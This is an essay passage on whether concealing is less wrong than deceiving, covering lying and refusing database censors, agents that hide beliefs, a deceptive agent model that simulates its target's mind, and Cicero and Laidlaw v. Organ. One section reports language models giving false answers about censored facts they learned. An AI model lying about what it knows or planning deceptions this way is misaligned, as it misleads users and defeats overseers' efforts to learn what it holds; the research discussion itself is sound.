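Refusing means that the censor withholds harmless answers, which may hurt people with nothing to hide. When the censor refuses to answer about everyone with no entry, those 20 applicants look as suspicious as the 5 who are ill, much as sellers without seals lost money because others hid theirs.

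Studer and Werner prove that a censor that never lies can't be both *minimally invasive* and *repudiating*. A minimally invasive censor changes an answer only when the true one would reveal a secret. A repudiating censor can plausibly deny every secret, even to someone who knows how it works. Suppose the record says "ill" and the employer asks about it. If the censor confirms the illness, it can no longer deny it. If it refuses to answer, it can plausibly deny the illness only if it would also have refused for some applicant who was not ill. But then it would have withheld an answer that revealed no secret, so it wouldn't be minimally invasive.

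### Lying about two secrets

A lying censor has a different difficulty. Suppose a company is developing a drone but not a boat. It treats both projects as secrets, so no rival may come to believe that either exists. The database can answer only "yes" or "no".

1. A rival asks whether the company is developing a drone or a boat. The true answer is "yes", and the censor gives it, because it doesn't reveal which.
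2. The rival asks about the drone. "Yes" would reveal the drone, so the censor says "no". But the rival can now infer that the company is developing a boat, which is also on the list.
3. The rival asks about the boat. "Yes" confirms a protected statement, and "no" contradicts the first two answers.

If the censor says "no" again, the rival knows that at least one of the three answers was a lie. The censor's mistake was to tell the truth at the beginning. A censor that protects secrets only by lying has to protect the statement "the company is developing a drone or a boat" as well as its two parts, so that it can consistently say "no" three times. The lying censor in Biskup, Seiler and Weibert's *Controlled Query Evaluation and Inference-Free View Updates* does this by lying whenever the true answer, together with the log, would imply that at least one of the secrets is true.

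A censor that refuses doesn't need this extra protection. It can truthfully say "yes" to the first question and refuse to answer the other two. The rival then knows that the company has one of the projects, but not which.

A censor that lies must therefore lie about more than the secrets, and sometimes the extra lie is impossible. A hospital can't protect a list of all its patients' possible diseases this way, because it would have to deny that its patients have any disease at all. Biskup and Weibert give an example in which, to prevent discrimination, an employer must not learn whether an applicant is male or not male. One of the two must be true, and if the censor can answer only "yes" or "no", either answer affirms something it is supposed to protect.

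The database can still keep the applicant's sex from the employer if it can claim to have no entry, which hides that it has the information. Biskup and Weibert give an example in which the aim is to hide that one knows something. Jim was supposed to do the housework but went to watch his team play football. His wife must not learn from him whether the team won, or even that he knows, since that would tell her where he was. If Jim may lie, he says that he doesn't know the result. If he may only refuse to answer, he must also refuse to talk about results on days when he stayed at home, because otherwise a refusal would give him away.

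Claiming not to know can also fail to protect a secret. Suppose a database stores only simple facts about who was at a party. It records that Ann was there and that Ben was not, both of which are secret, and it has nothing about Carl. A user asks, "If Carl was there, was Ann?" and then, "If Ben was there, was Carl?" The database implies that the answer to both is "yes", and neither answer reveals a secret yet. Then the user asks whether Carl was there.

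"Yes" reveals that Ann was there, and "no" reveals that Ben was not. The true answer, "unknown", reveals both. The database stores only simple facts, so with no entry on Carl, it could have confirmed the first conditional only if it contained the fact that Ann was there. Likewise, it could have confirmed the second only if it contained the fact that Ben was not there. Biskup and Weibert call this a "hopeless situation" for a censor that can only lie.

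They suggest two solutions. The censor can give wider protection from the start, as in the case of the drone and the boat, or it can lie when a safe lie is available and refuse when every possible answer would be harmful. In the second method, the decision to refuse must not depend on the true answer, so that a refusal reveals nothing. A censor that combines lying and refusal in this way has to protect only the individual secrets, and it refuses less often than one that never lies.

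Studer and Werner argue that this combination is unnecessary for databases that can store complicated statements as well as simple facts. Such a database can contain just the statement that Ann was there if Carl was, so the answer "unknown" about Carl no longer shows that it has an entry on Ann. In their system, a user can infer almost nothing from "unknown", which makes it a safe lie. They describe a lying censor that is both minimally invasive and repudiating, which a truthful censor can't be. More recently, Bonatti, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies*, work on such systems for databases organised around a formal description of their subject.

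### Whether a lying censor deceives

The last two rows of the table suggest that lying's apparent advantage for the censor's owner depends on what the user knows. An employer who knows the lying rule doesn't believe "no entry" when she reads it. She reasons that the record either has no entry or says "ill", and her credence rises to 0.2, just as it would if the censor had refused in the same cases. Like the buyer who knows that every merchant denies having met other ships, she doesn't find out the truth, but she doesn't form a false belief either. She can also rely on the answer "healthy", because the censor gives it only when it is true.

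An employer who trusts the system believes that an ill applicant's record has no entry. The same answer therefore conceals the illness from one user and deceives another about the record. The proof that the lying censor protects its secrets requires only that two different databases give the same answers, so it holds whether or not anyone believes the lies.

An owner who hides the rule so that users will take "no entry" at face value is trying to deceive them, like the seller who counts on a naive buyer. In the example of the drone and the boat, a rival who trusts the answers and hears "no" three times is wrong about the drone and about whether there is at least one project. A rival who knows the rule learns nothing from the three answers.

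Some researchers who study lying censors explicitly assume that users believe every answer, arguing that there would otherwise be no point in asking. This seems too strong, because a user who knows when a system lies can still learn a good deal from it, as the employer who relies on "healthy" does. The assumption fits better where users know that the system lies but not when.

### Requests to change the database

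Users often want to change a database as well as consult it, and letting them do so gives them new ways to learn its secrets. Biskup and colleagues describe two of these ways.

A hospital requires at least one of two nurses to be on duty, and the system must keep secret that the second nurse is on duty. A user asks the system to put the first nurse on duty, and it replies that it has changed her status. The user can infer that the first nurse was off duty before, so the second must have been on. In this case, the system leaks the secret by accepting the request.

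Denying a request can leak just as much. Suppose a protected witness is in room 5, where the rules allow only one patient. A clerk who doesn't know the witness is there tries to assign Ann to the room. If the system rejects the assignment as against the rules, the clerk can infer that somebody is already in the room.

Biskup and colleagues propose that the system lie about the update. In the first case, it replies that the first nurse was already on duty. In the second, it tells the clerk that it has put Ann in room 5. It does not change the database in either case, so the first nurse stays off duty and Ann has no room.

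They prove that this protects the secrets. But in the examples, a lie about an update can be worse for the user than a lie about a fact, because the clerk asked the system to do something and will now act as if it had. When Ann arrives at room 5, she will find the witness, which will reveal the secret in a way the censor couldn't prevent. Databases with several levels of security clearance do something similar. If a user with low clearance tries to enter something that already exists at a higher level, the system accepts his entry and stores both versions.

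Tadros instead has the system refuse some changes. She reports that database researchers had previously thought a system that refuses changes could not both keep its secrets and enforce rules like the one about room 5. As with questions, the system can't refuse only when the secret is at stake, so it may sometimes refuse a harmless request from the clerk, though he will then know that Ann still needs a room.

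### Hiding what one believes

Tadros's dissertation is mainly about software agents that form beliefs and exchange information with each other. Unlike a database, which reports what it contains, such an agent draws conclusions from incomplete information and may later revise them. In the dissertation, an agent D tries to hide some of its beliefs from an agent A, which asks D questions and gives it new information.

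In her example, D negotiates for a manufacturer and A for a company that supplies parts. The manufacturer doesn't want suppliers to know that a planned product has proved feasible, because they might spread the news to increase demand for their parts. It also wants to hide that it has already agreed to buy part 1 from a rival supplier. The conversation goes roughly as follows.

1. A asks whether the product would be feasible if A's company could supply part 2. D says yes.
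2. A says that the company can supply part 2. D acknowledges this.
3. A says that part 2 is incompatible with the rival's part 1. D acknowledges this too.
4. A asks whether the product is feasible. D says no.

D never said that the product was feasible, but A can work out that D thought so after step 2. The answer in step 4 then reveals the agreement with the rival, because the incompatibility would make the product unfeasible only if the manufacturer was planning to use the rival's part.

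In the rest of the dialogue, A asks whether the product would be feasible if the incompatibility were resolved. D says yes, A reports that the incompatibility has been resolved, and D acknowledges the report. A can now conclude that D considers the product feasible again.

D's acknowledgements are part of the problem, even though they contain no information about the product. A knows that D will draw conclusions from the news, and knows from step 1 what one of them will be. So A can, in effect, give D a belief and know that D has it.

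Tadros distinguishes two kinds of news D might receive. A *revision* is new information about the situation as it is, like the report that the parts are incompatible. An *update* is news that the situation has changed, like the report that the incompatibility has been resolved. The difference matters for secrecy because D's earlier belief may still be worth hiding after an update. Even if D now thinks the product is not feasible, the manufacturer may not want anyone to know that D thought otherwise last week. Tadros therefore lets D protect past beliefs separately from present ones.

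D protects its beliefs by simulating A's reasoning. Before each reply, it works out what A could infer from the reply and everything that has happened so far, and refuses to answer if A might learn a protected belief. In the example, D might refuse to answer the hypothetical question in step 1, so A would learn much less from D's later acknowledgements.

The simulation is difficult because D's conclusions are provisional. An agent that believes the product is feasible may give up this belief when it hears about a new problem, without rejecting anything it was told before. In classical logic, extra information never removes a conclusion, so A could combine what D has accepted. When conclusions are provisional, A has to know something about how D reasons, and D may have hidden some of its starting assumptions. Tadros therefore has D consider what A could conclude about D's beliefs given only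 a general description of how D reasons.

D hides what it believes about the product, and that belief could be false if the feasibility study is wrong. The formula for keeping a true secret still applies, as long as the secret is that D *believes* the product is feasible. A rival who discovers this may know nothing about whether the product will work, but he knows what the manufacturer is likely to do.

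### A deceiver that represents its target's mind

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that uses a similar simulation for the opposite purpose. The model has two software agents, Donald and Ivan. Ivan asks questions, and Donald's goal is for Ivan to reach a conclusion that Donald believes to be false. Donald has a simple version of what psychologists call "theory of mind", the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. Donald starts with a list of beliefs about what Ivan believes and simulates how Ivan would reason from them.

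For each answer he could give, Donald assumes that Ivan will accept it, adds it to Ivan's other beliefs, and checks what Ivan would conclude. An answer is suitable if it leads Ivan to the conclusion Donald wants. The merchant at Rhodes could use the same method. Suppose the buyer believes that the harbourmaster hires extra porters whenever he expects more ships, and the merchant knows this. If the merchant tells her that the harbourmaster has hired none, she will infer that no ships are coming. His statement may even be true, since the harbourmaster hasn't heard about the ships either.

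Sarkadi and colleagues set three preconditions for a deceptive interaction:

- Ivan knows that there is something he doesn't know, which is why he asks.
- Ivan does not yet have the belief that Donald wants him to reach.
- Donald has a theory of Ivan's mind.

They admit that the first is not strictly necessary, because Donald could volunteer information that Ivan never thought to ask for. They consider the other two essential to the model. The second rules out the merchant who maintains a buyer's false belief, which many philosophers count as deception. This simplifies the model, and they say that cases in which Ivan already has an opinion are worth exploring.

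The third precondition is more controversial. Sarkadi and colleagues argue that if Donald can't tell what Ivan will infer, any false belief that results is an accident. This is plausible for elaborate plans, such as the one about the porters. But a merchant who shouts to a crowd that no ships are coming needs to assume only that some of his listeners will believe him. If that assumption counts as a theory of mind, the condition is easy to satisfy.

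Their definition also requires the deceiver to have a further goal, so it excludes Larry, who tells strangers false stories because he enjoys it. It defines deception as an intention and reserves "successful deception" for cases where Ivan reaches the false conclusion. "Deceive" is more usually considered a success verb, which would mean that Donald has only tried to deceive Ivan until Ivan reaches that conclusion.

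Donald also estimates his chance of success before he speaks. He multiplies how much he thinks Ivan trusts him by his confidence in his picture of Ivan's mind. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the result is 0.48. A "reckless" deceiver goes ahead if the result is at least 0.25, while a "cautious" one requires 0.75 and otherwise tells the truth. The cautious threshold is very hard to reach, since even two values of 0.85 give only 0.72.

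A "credulous" Ivan accepts an answer if his trust in Donald is at least 0.25, and a "sceptical" one only if it is at least 0.75. Donald's formula for estimating his chance of success leaves out how sceptical Ivan is, which makes the estimate less useful. For example, if Ivan is sceptical and his trust is 0.7, he will not accept the answer. But Donald will put his chance of success at 0.7 if he has read Ivan's trust correctly and is sure of his picture of Ivan's beliefs.

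Tadros's D and Sarkadi's Donald both have to imagine how another agent thinks, but they can tolerate different mistakes. D has to consider every inference A might draw. If it overestimates A, it will usually just refuse more questions than necessary, but if it underestimates A, it may reveal a secret. Donald needs Ivan to draw one particular inference, so he also fails if he overestimates Ivan. For example, a buyer who has never noticed any connection between porters and ships will learn nothing from the merchant's remark about the harbourmaster.

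### Refusals and lies from language models

Language models are a less clear-cut example of the choice between refusing and lying. Some Chinese models refuse to discuss certain facts that are censored in China, and sometimes give false answers about them, even though they learned the facts in training. The lies make it harder than the refusals do for investigators to find out what such a model has learned.

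A secret can be harder to extract from a language model that lies than from one that refuses to answer, partly because a model can give a different answer each time it receives the same question. If an investigator asks a refusing model a thousand times, it may answer truthfully once or twice, and she will easily recognise those answers among the refusals. If the model lies instead, she has to work out which of the thousand answers, if any, are true.

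A database censor with a fixed rule doesn't have this weakness, because repeating a question reveals nothing new. The employer who knew the lying rule was also better off than the investigator, because she could work out exactly which answers to distrust. A lie therefore gave her as much information as a refusal would have. The investigator has no such rule, so a false answer may leave her with a false belief, whereas a refusal would only leave her without an answer.

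## Whether concealing is less wrong than deceiving

The merchant at Rhodes can charge his customers famine prices whether he keeps quiet about the other ships or lies about them. According to Mahon, most people think that keeping secrets is generally permissible and that lying is generally wrong, so they would presumably think worse of the merchant if he lied. Philosophers disagree about whether this moral difference is real, and about how much it would excuse.

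### The dispute over the grain

Cicero has the Stoic Diogenes of Babylon defend the merchant, and Diogenes' pupil Antipater of Tarsus argue against him. Diogenes thinks that a seller must declare any defects the law requires him to, and must not misrepresent his goods, but may otherwise get the best price he can. He argues that the merchant wrongs nobody, because he has brought his grain to market and asks no more than other sellers.

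Antipater answers that people are born with a duty to serve their community, so the merchant should not conceal from hungry people that relief is near. Diogenes objects to the word "conceal", because not telling someone a thing is different from concealing it. He is not telling Antipater about the nature of the gods, which would be more useful to know than the price of wheat, but he is not concealing it either. He adds that if human fellowship ruled out private property, people should give everything away instead of selling it.

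Cicero sides with Antipater. He accepts that silence alone is not concealment. He says a person conceals something when, for his own profit, he wants others not to know what he knows, although it is in their interest to know it. The example of the gods does not fit this definition, because Diogenes gains nothing from Antipater's ignorance of them. The point about property is also weak, because the merchant would keep his grain after telling the buyers about the ships and could still sell it for what informed buyers would pay.

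Cicero's definition covers too much if "in their interest" means anything that would benefit them. A thief would benefit from knowing a bank customer's PIN, and the customer keeps it from him for her own profit, but she does nothing wrong. The information has to concern the other person in a way that gives him some claim to it. The underlying disagreement between Diogenes and Antipater is about whether the buyers have such a claim to know about the ships.

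Antipater and Diogenes also argue about a man selling a house that only he knows has rotten timber and vermin in the bedrooms. Antipater compares his silence to refusing to show a lost traveller the way, which the Athenians punished with a public curse. He thinks the silence is even worse, because the seller knowingly leads the buyer into a mistake. Diogenes replies that the seller did not even urge anyone to buy, and that it would be absurd for an auctioneer to announce that the house he is selling is unhealthy.

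His defence works better for the grain than for the house, because the grain is as good as the buyer thinks it is and the house is not. Roman law already required people who sold land or buildings to declare the defects they knew about. The augurs, priests who watched for omens, ordered Tiberius Claudius Centumalus to pull down the parts of his house that blocked their view. He then put the house up for sale without mentioning the order, and a judge made him compensate the buyer. In another case, Marius Gratidianus sold a house back to its previous owner without mentioning a legal burden on it. His lawyer argued that he didn't need to, because the previous owner already knew about it. If this is right, a seller's silence wrongs only a buyer who lacks the information.

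Cicero thinks that lying is worse than keeping silent. He asks what we should think of people who say false things, if we blame even those who keep silent, and then tells the story of a banker called Pythius. Pythius gets a crowd of fishermen to fish in front of his villa on the day that Canius, a possible buyer, comes to dinner, and tells him that all the fish in Syracuse are there. Canius pays whatever Pythius asks, and the next day he finds no boats. Cicero therefore condemns the merchant without claiming that silence is as bad as lying, but he gives no argument for the difference.

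### A buyer who kept quiet

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), the buyer, Hector Organ, had news that would raise the price of what he was buying. On the night of 18 February 1815, three men brought word to New Orleans that American and British negotiators had signed a peace treaty. One man's brother, who had a share in the profits from the purchase, told Organ early the next morning.

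Organ had been bargaining for 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco with Francis Girault, of the firm Peter Laidlaw & Co. He called on Girault soon after sunrise. Girault had not heard about the treaty and asked if there was any news that might raise the price. Organ bought the tobacco for $7,544.69. A handbill made the news public at eight o'clock, and tobacco rose 30 to 50 per cent in value, which made Organ's purchase worth about $2,260 to $3,770 more. The next day the firm took the tobacco back by force, and Organ sued.

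The trial judge told the jury to find for Organ, since there was no evidence that he had said or suggested anything to make Girault think there was no news. Before the U.S. Supreme Court, the firm's lawyer stressed that Organ had stayed silent when Girault asked him. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled that a buyer need not pass on news of outside events that might affect the price, but that neither side may say or do anything "tending to impose upon the other" (quoted in *Paddock v. Strobridge*, a Vermont case of 1857). He held that the jury should have decided whether Organ had imposed on Girault, and the Court sent the case back for a new trial.

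The ruling depends on the difference between leaving someone uninformed and misleading him, and Girault's question makes it hard to tell which Organ did. A suspicious seller could have taken Organ's silence as a warning, because a buyer who had heard nothing would have said so. But if Girault took it to mean "no", as the judge did with Eric Meza's silence during jury selection, Organ gave him a false belief.

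One of the U.S. Supreme Court's reasons was that a duty to tell would be hard to limit when both sides have equal access to information. But Girault did not have equal access at sunrise, because Organ had learned of the treaty through a private connection before the handbill appeared.

The French jurist Robert-Joseph Pothier discusses Cicero's merchant in a passage translated in a note in the U.S. Supreme Court's official report. He says sellers must in conscience reveal everything about the thing they are selling that the buyer has an interest in knowing, even a bad neighbour, because a sale requires equality and the person who knows more has an advantage. Yet he finds Cicero's verdict on the grain "somewhat difficult to maintain", and reports that most writers on natural law thought it unreasonable. In their view, the merchant need only describe his grain honestly and sell it at the current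 price.

Pothier's argument from equality seems to apply to the ships as well. A seller who knows that prices will collapse tomorrow has as great an advantage as one who knows the sacks have weevils. Another note gives a more practical reason for allowing silence. Chief Justice Gibson thought the old principle of equality would stop modern trade. This may explain why courts should not force merchants to tell everything, but it does not make the merchant's silence honourable. Pothier himself distinguishes what the law will enforce from what conscience requires.

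### Whether every secret needs a justification

Sissela Bok holds that there is a presumption against lying but not against secrecy, so every lie needs a justification but some secrets do not. In her view, lying is *prima facie* wrong, meaning that it is wrong unless some other consideration, such as saving a life, removes the wrongness. Keeping a secret need not be prima facie wrong, so if a buyer complains that the merchant did not mention the ships, the buyer must explain why he should have.

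Mahon thinks that people with very different moral theories could accept this. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences may adopt the rule of thumb that lying usually does more harm than telling the truth, while keeping secrets usually does less harm than telling everyone everything. Kant is stricter about lying and, on Mahon's reading, never permits it, but he agrees with Bok that people may keep secrets.

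Mahon himself argues that keeping a secret also needs a justification, though a weaker one than a lie. Suppose that two friends at a conference in New York are discussing where to go on their free afternoon. One of them knows about a new art gallery that the other would enjoy, and does not mention it. Mahon says that this is arguably wrong. The harm can't be what makes it wrong, because a stranger whose conversation she merely overheard would miss the gallery too, and it is not clear that she should interrupt to tell him. His argument has four steps:

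1. The keeper believes that the information is relevant to the conversation.
2. If she lacked it and her friend had it, she would rationally want him to share it.
3. They do not differ in any way that matters, because neither knows everything and both depend on others for information.
4. By keeping the information to herself, she therefore treats him as less deserving of it than she is, only because he is not her.

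She thus fails to respect him as an equal. Mahon accepts that many secrets are all right, including surprise parties, secret ballots and the names of authors and reviewers in academic publishing. He says that these secrets still need a justification, but that they have good ones.

The second step is the weakest. A poker player wants to see her opponent's cards, which are highly relevant to the game, but she does not think he ought to show them to her. A person can therefore want information from someone without having a claim to it. Mahon could answer that the players have agreed to hide their cards, and that this agreement justifies hiding them. The question in the Rhodes case is then whether buyers and sellers in a market have agreed to something similar. Diogenes would say that they have, but a hungry buyer who has nowhere else to go might reasonably deny it.

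Mahon's argument also doesn't explain why lying is worse than concealing. He adapted it from Kant's argument against lying, and a liar likewise gives herself an advantage that she would not want others to take. If failing to respect equality is all that is wrong with both acts, they should be equally wrong, so something else must make lying worse.

Mahon's view also has an awkward consequence. The merchant who sincerely considers the ships irrelevant to the sale is only reticent by Mahon's definition, and Mahon thinks reticence is permissible in itself. So this merchant would need no justification for his silence, while a more scrupulous merchant who said equally little would.

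Chisholm and Feehan are even stricter about silence. Of their eight kinds of deception, they rank allowing someone to go without a true belief as the least bad in itself, but still bad. That seems too harsh if it means that a passenger does something slightly bad whenever he doesn't tell a stranger what he had for breakfast.

### Whether making people ignorant is just as bad

Fallis goes further than Mahon. In *Is Making People Ignorant as Bad as Deceiving Them?* he says that concealing is arguably as wrong as deceiving. According to Mahon, Fallis reasons that someone who keeps another person ignorant also manipulates her epistemic state, and through it what she does. If this is what makes deception wrong, concealment is wrong for the same reason, even if it produces no false belief.

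The merchant who confines his crew fits this argument well, because he controls what his customers find out in order to control what they pay. The unfaithful spouses in the abstract titled *Introduction*, who hide the evidence of their affairs, also fit it well.

Mahon objects that Fallis's argument removes the moral difference between reticence and secrecy. The aeroplane passenger who keeps quiet about his tumour leaves the stranger ignorant, and his children too if he does not tell them. Mahon says that if silence is wrong because he wants someone to remain ignorant, the two silences should be equally wrong, but the silence towards his children seems worse.

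Fallis has a reasonable answer to this. Two acts can be wrong for the same reason without being equally wrong overall, and the man's children have a claim on him that the stranger lacks. Lying to one's children about a serious illness may also be worse than telling a stranger the same lie, but the lie to the stranger is still deception.

A better test keeps the target the same and changes only what the man does. Suppose the stranger asks about his health. He can change the subject or say he has never been better. Either reply may keep her from learning about the tumour, and he may want that in both cases. Many people would feel that the lie needs a little more excuse, even though she has no claim to the information. This is hard to explain if the two acts are morally equivalent.

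This may be partly because the change of subject leaves her freer. She can notice that he has not answered, and can draw her own conclusions or ask again. The grain buyer who knows that she does not know whether ships are coming can likewise wait a day before she pays. But a buyer in deep ignorance has never thought about other ships, so she has no more reason to wait than one who believes the merchant's lie. The abstract titled *Introduction* also describes deliberately creating deep ignorance as similar in structure to deliberately creating a false belief. Fallis's claim is therefore more convincing for targets in deep ignorance than for those who know there is something to find out.

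### What a false belief adds

Fehige and Wessels explain why frustrating someone's desire not to have false beliefs harms her even if she never finds out. On the theory they adopt, a person's welfare is the fulfilment of her desires, and a desire is fulfilled if what she wants is the case, whether or not she knows it. In their example, Mary is dying and makes you promise to get her novel published. If you break the promise, she will never be disappointed, but on this theory she is worse off because her desire for the novel to be published is unfulfilled.

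A lie that Mary never discovers harms her in the same way. The false belief is part of the harm as well as a cause of it.

But Fehige and Wessels add that people also have countless desires for true beliefs. The table shows what happens to a buyer who has both desires.

| The buyer | Her desire not to be wrong about the ships | Her desire to believe the truth about them |
|---|---|---|
| Is undecided because the merchant hid the news | Fulfilled | Frustrated |
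| Believes the merchant's lie | Frustrated | Frustrated |
| Keeps her own false belief because the merchant hid the news | Frustrated | Frustrated |
| Still believes the fisherman after the merchant has discredited him | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |

Other things being equal, being lied to is worse for her than being left undecided, because it frustrates her desire not to be wrong as well as her desire to know. But the difference is only one of degree, so hiding an important fact can do more harm than lying about a small one. For example, an urgent wish to know whether food is coming may matter more than a mild dislike of being wrong about something trivial.

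The argument also explains why silence about unimportant things seems harmless when lying about them does not. The buyer may not care what the merchant paid for his ship, so his silence doesn't frustrate any desire of hers, but she may still dislike believing something false about the price.

However, the argument doesn't always favour the person who hides something over the person who lies. In the third row of the table, the merchant says nothing false, but the buyer ends up as badly off as if the merchant had lied. The argument also seems to leave something out, because discrediting the fisherman, in the last row, frustrates neither desire. It would count as a harm in this theory only if it frustrated a further desire, such as the desire to know the truth and not merely believe it.

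Medicine offers cases like the one in the third row. *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies*, an article on the relationship between doctors and patients, describes a hypothetical case where two people end up with the same false belief, though only one received misleading information. The article also discusses the objection that lying damages trust in a community more than other forms of deception, and replies that withholding information can be just as damaging. Both claims depend on the circumstances. Patients who know that their doctors never volunteer bad news may still trust direct answers, but only if the doctors don't lie.

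### Misleading and not revealing

William Lycan's *The morality of deception* argues against the view, held by some, that lying, misleading, concealing, withholding and not disclosing lie on a single scale, each a little less deceptive and a little less wrong than the one before. Lycan finds no good argument that a plain lie is worse, other things being equal, than deceiving someone by implicature. He does find a break between misleading and merely not revealing, although he thinks that silence can sometimes be wrong too.

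On this view, Pythius acts no better by letting the fishing boats mislead Canius than by lying to him. This seems right, since he intends to give Canius the same false belief either way. By contrast, a merchant who does not mention the ships gives his buyer no answer to the question, true or false. If his silence is wrong, that is because it is greedy or unkind, or because he owed her the information.

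One reason to treat deceiving as worse than concealing is that anyone who speaks invites the hearer to rely on him. If Canius asks Pythius about the fish and Pythius gives a reply meant to mislead him, Canius has some right to complain. A buyer who asks the merchant nothing and is told nothing has not relied on him in this way.

The merchant who confines his crew is harder to place. He goes further than keeping silent, because he stops other people from revealing the news, but he need not mislead anyone. He belongs with the silent merchant if what matters is whether he invited the buyer to rely on him, but he is closer to the liar if what matters is whether he interfered with her attempts to learn the truth.

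### How people judge silence

In *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991), the psychologists Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron asked people to judge John, a tennis player who is having dinner with Ivan, his opponent in an upcoming important match. John knows that the restaurant's salad dressing contains something that will make Ivan ill, and he wants that to happen. In one version, he recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it before John can recommend it, and John says nothing. Many participants thought the recommendation was more immoral than the silence, although John's intention and the result were the same in both versions.

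Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the experiment in 2020 with 313 participants, each of whom judged only one version. They again found that people judged the harmful act more severely than the harmful omission, by a little under half a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen judgement of the act would be harsher than a randomly chosen judgement of the omission about 63% of the time.

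Todd Rogers and colleagues (2017) studied *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements, in two pilot studies and six experiments on negotiation. People who paltered tended to emphasize that their statements were true, while the people they misled focused on the false impression. Those who were misled judged paltering especially harshly when it came in response to a direct question. By this standard, Girault's question to Organ matters morally as well as legally, although Organ stayed silent rather than paltering.

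The dressing experiment does not directly compare concealing with deceiving. In both versions, Ivan wrongly thinks the dressing is safe, so the participants were comparing speech with silence, not false belief with ignorance. To test Fallis's claim, an experiment would have to compare a target who ends up mistaken with one who ends up undecided, and keep everything else the same, including whether the keeper speaks.

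Such results also cannot show that the participants were right. Spranca and colleagues regard the preference for harmful omissions as a bias, in which people apply a useful rule where the reason for it is missing. They found that judgements depended partly on whether the person physically moved, which hardly seems to matter morally. But they also found that judgements depended on whether the harm would have happened without the person, which is at least a possible reason for excusing silence.

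If the merchant had never come to Rhodes, the buyers would not have heard about the ships from him or his sailors, so he leaves them no worse informed by staying silent or confining his crew. If he lies to an undecided buyer, she is worse informed than if he had stayed at home. Paying the fisherman to keep quiet also leaves buyers worse informed, although it need not give anyone a false belief. The comparison with his absence therefore excuses some concealment but not all of it. Antipater would not accept it as an excuse for any concealment, because the Athenians cursed anyone who refused to direct a lost traveller, even though the meeting left the traveller no worse off.
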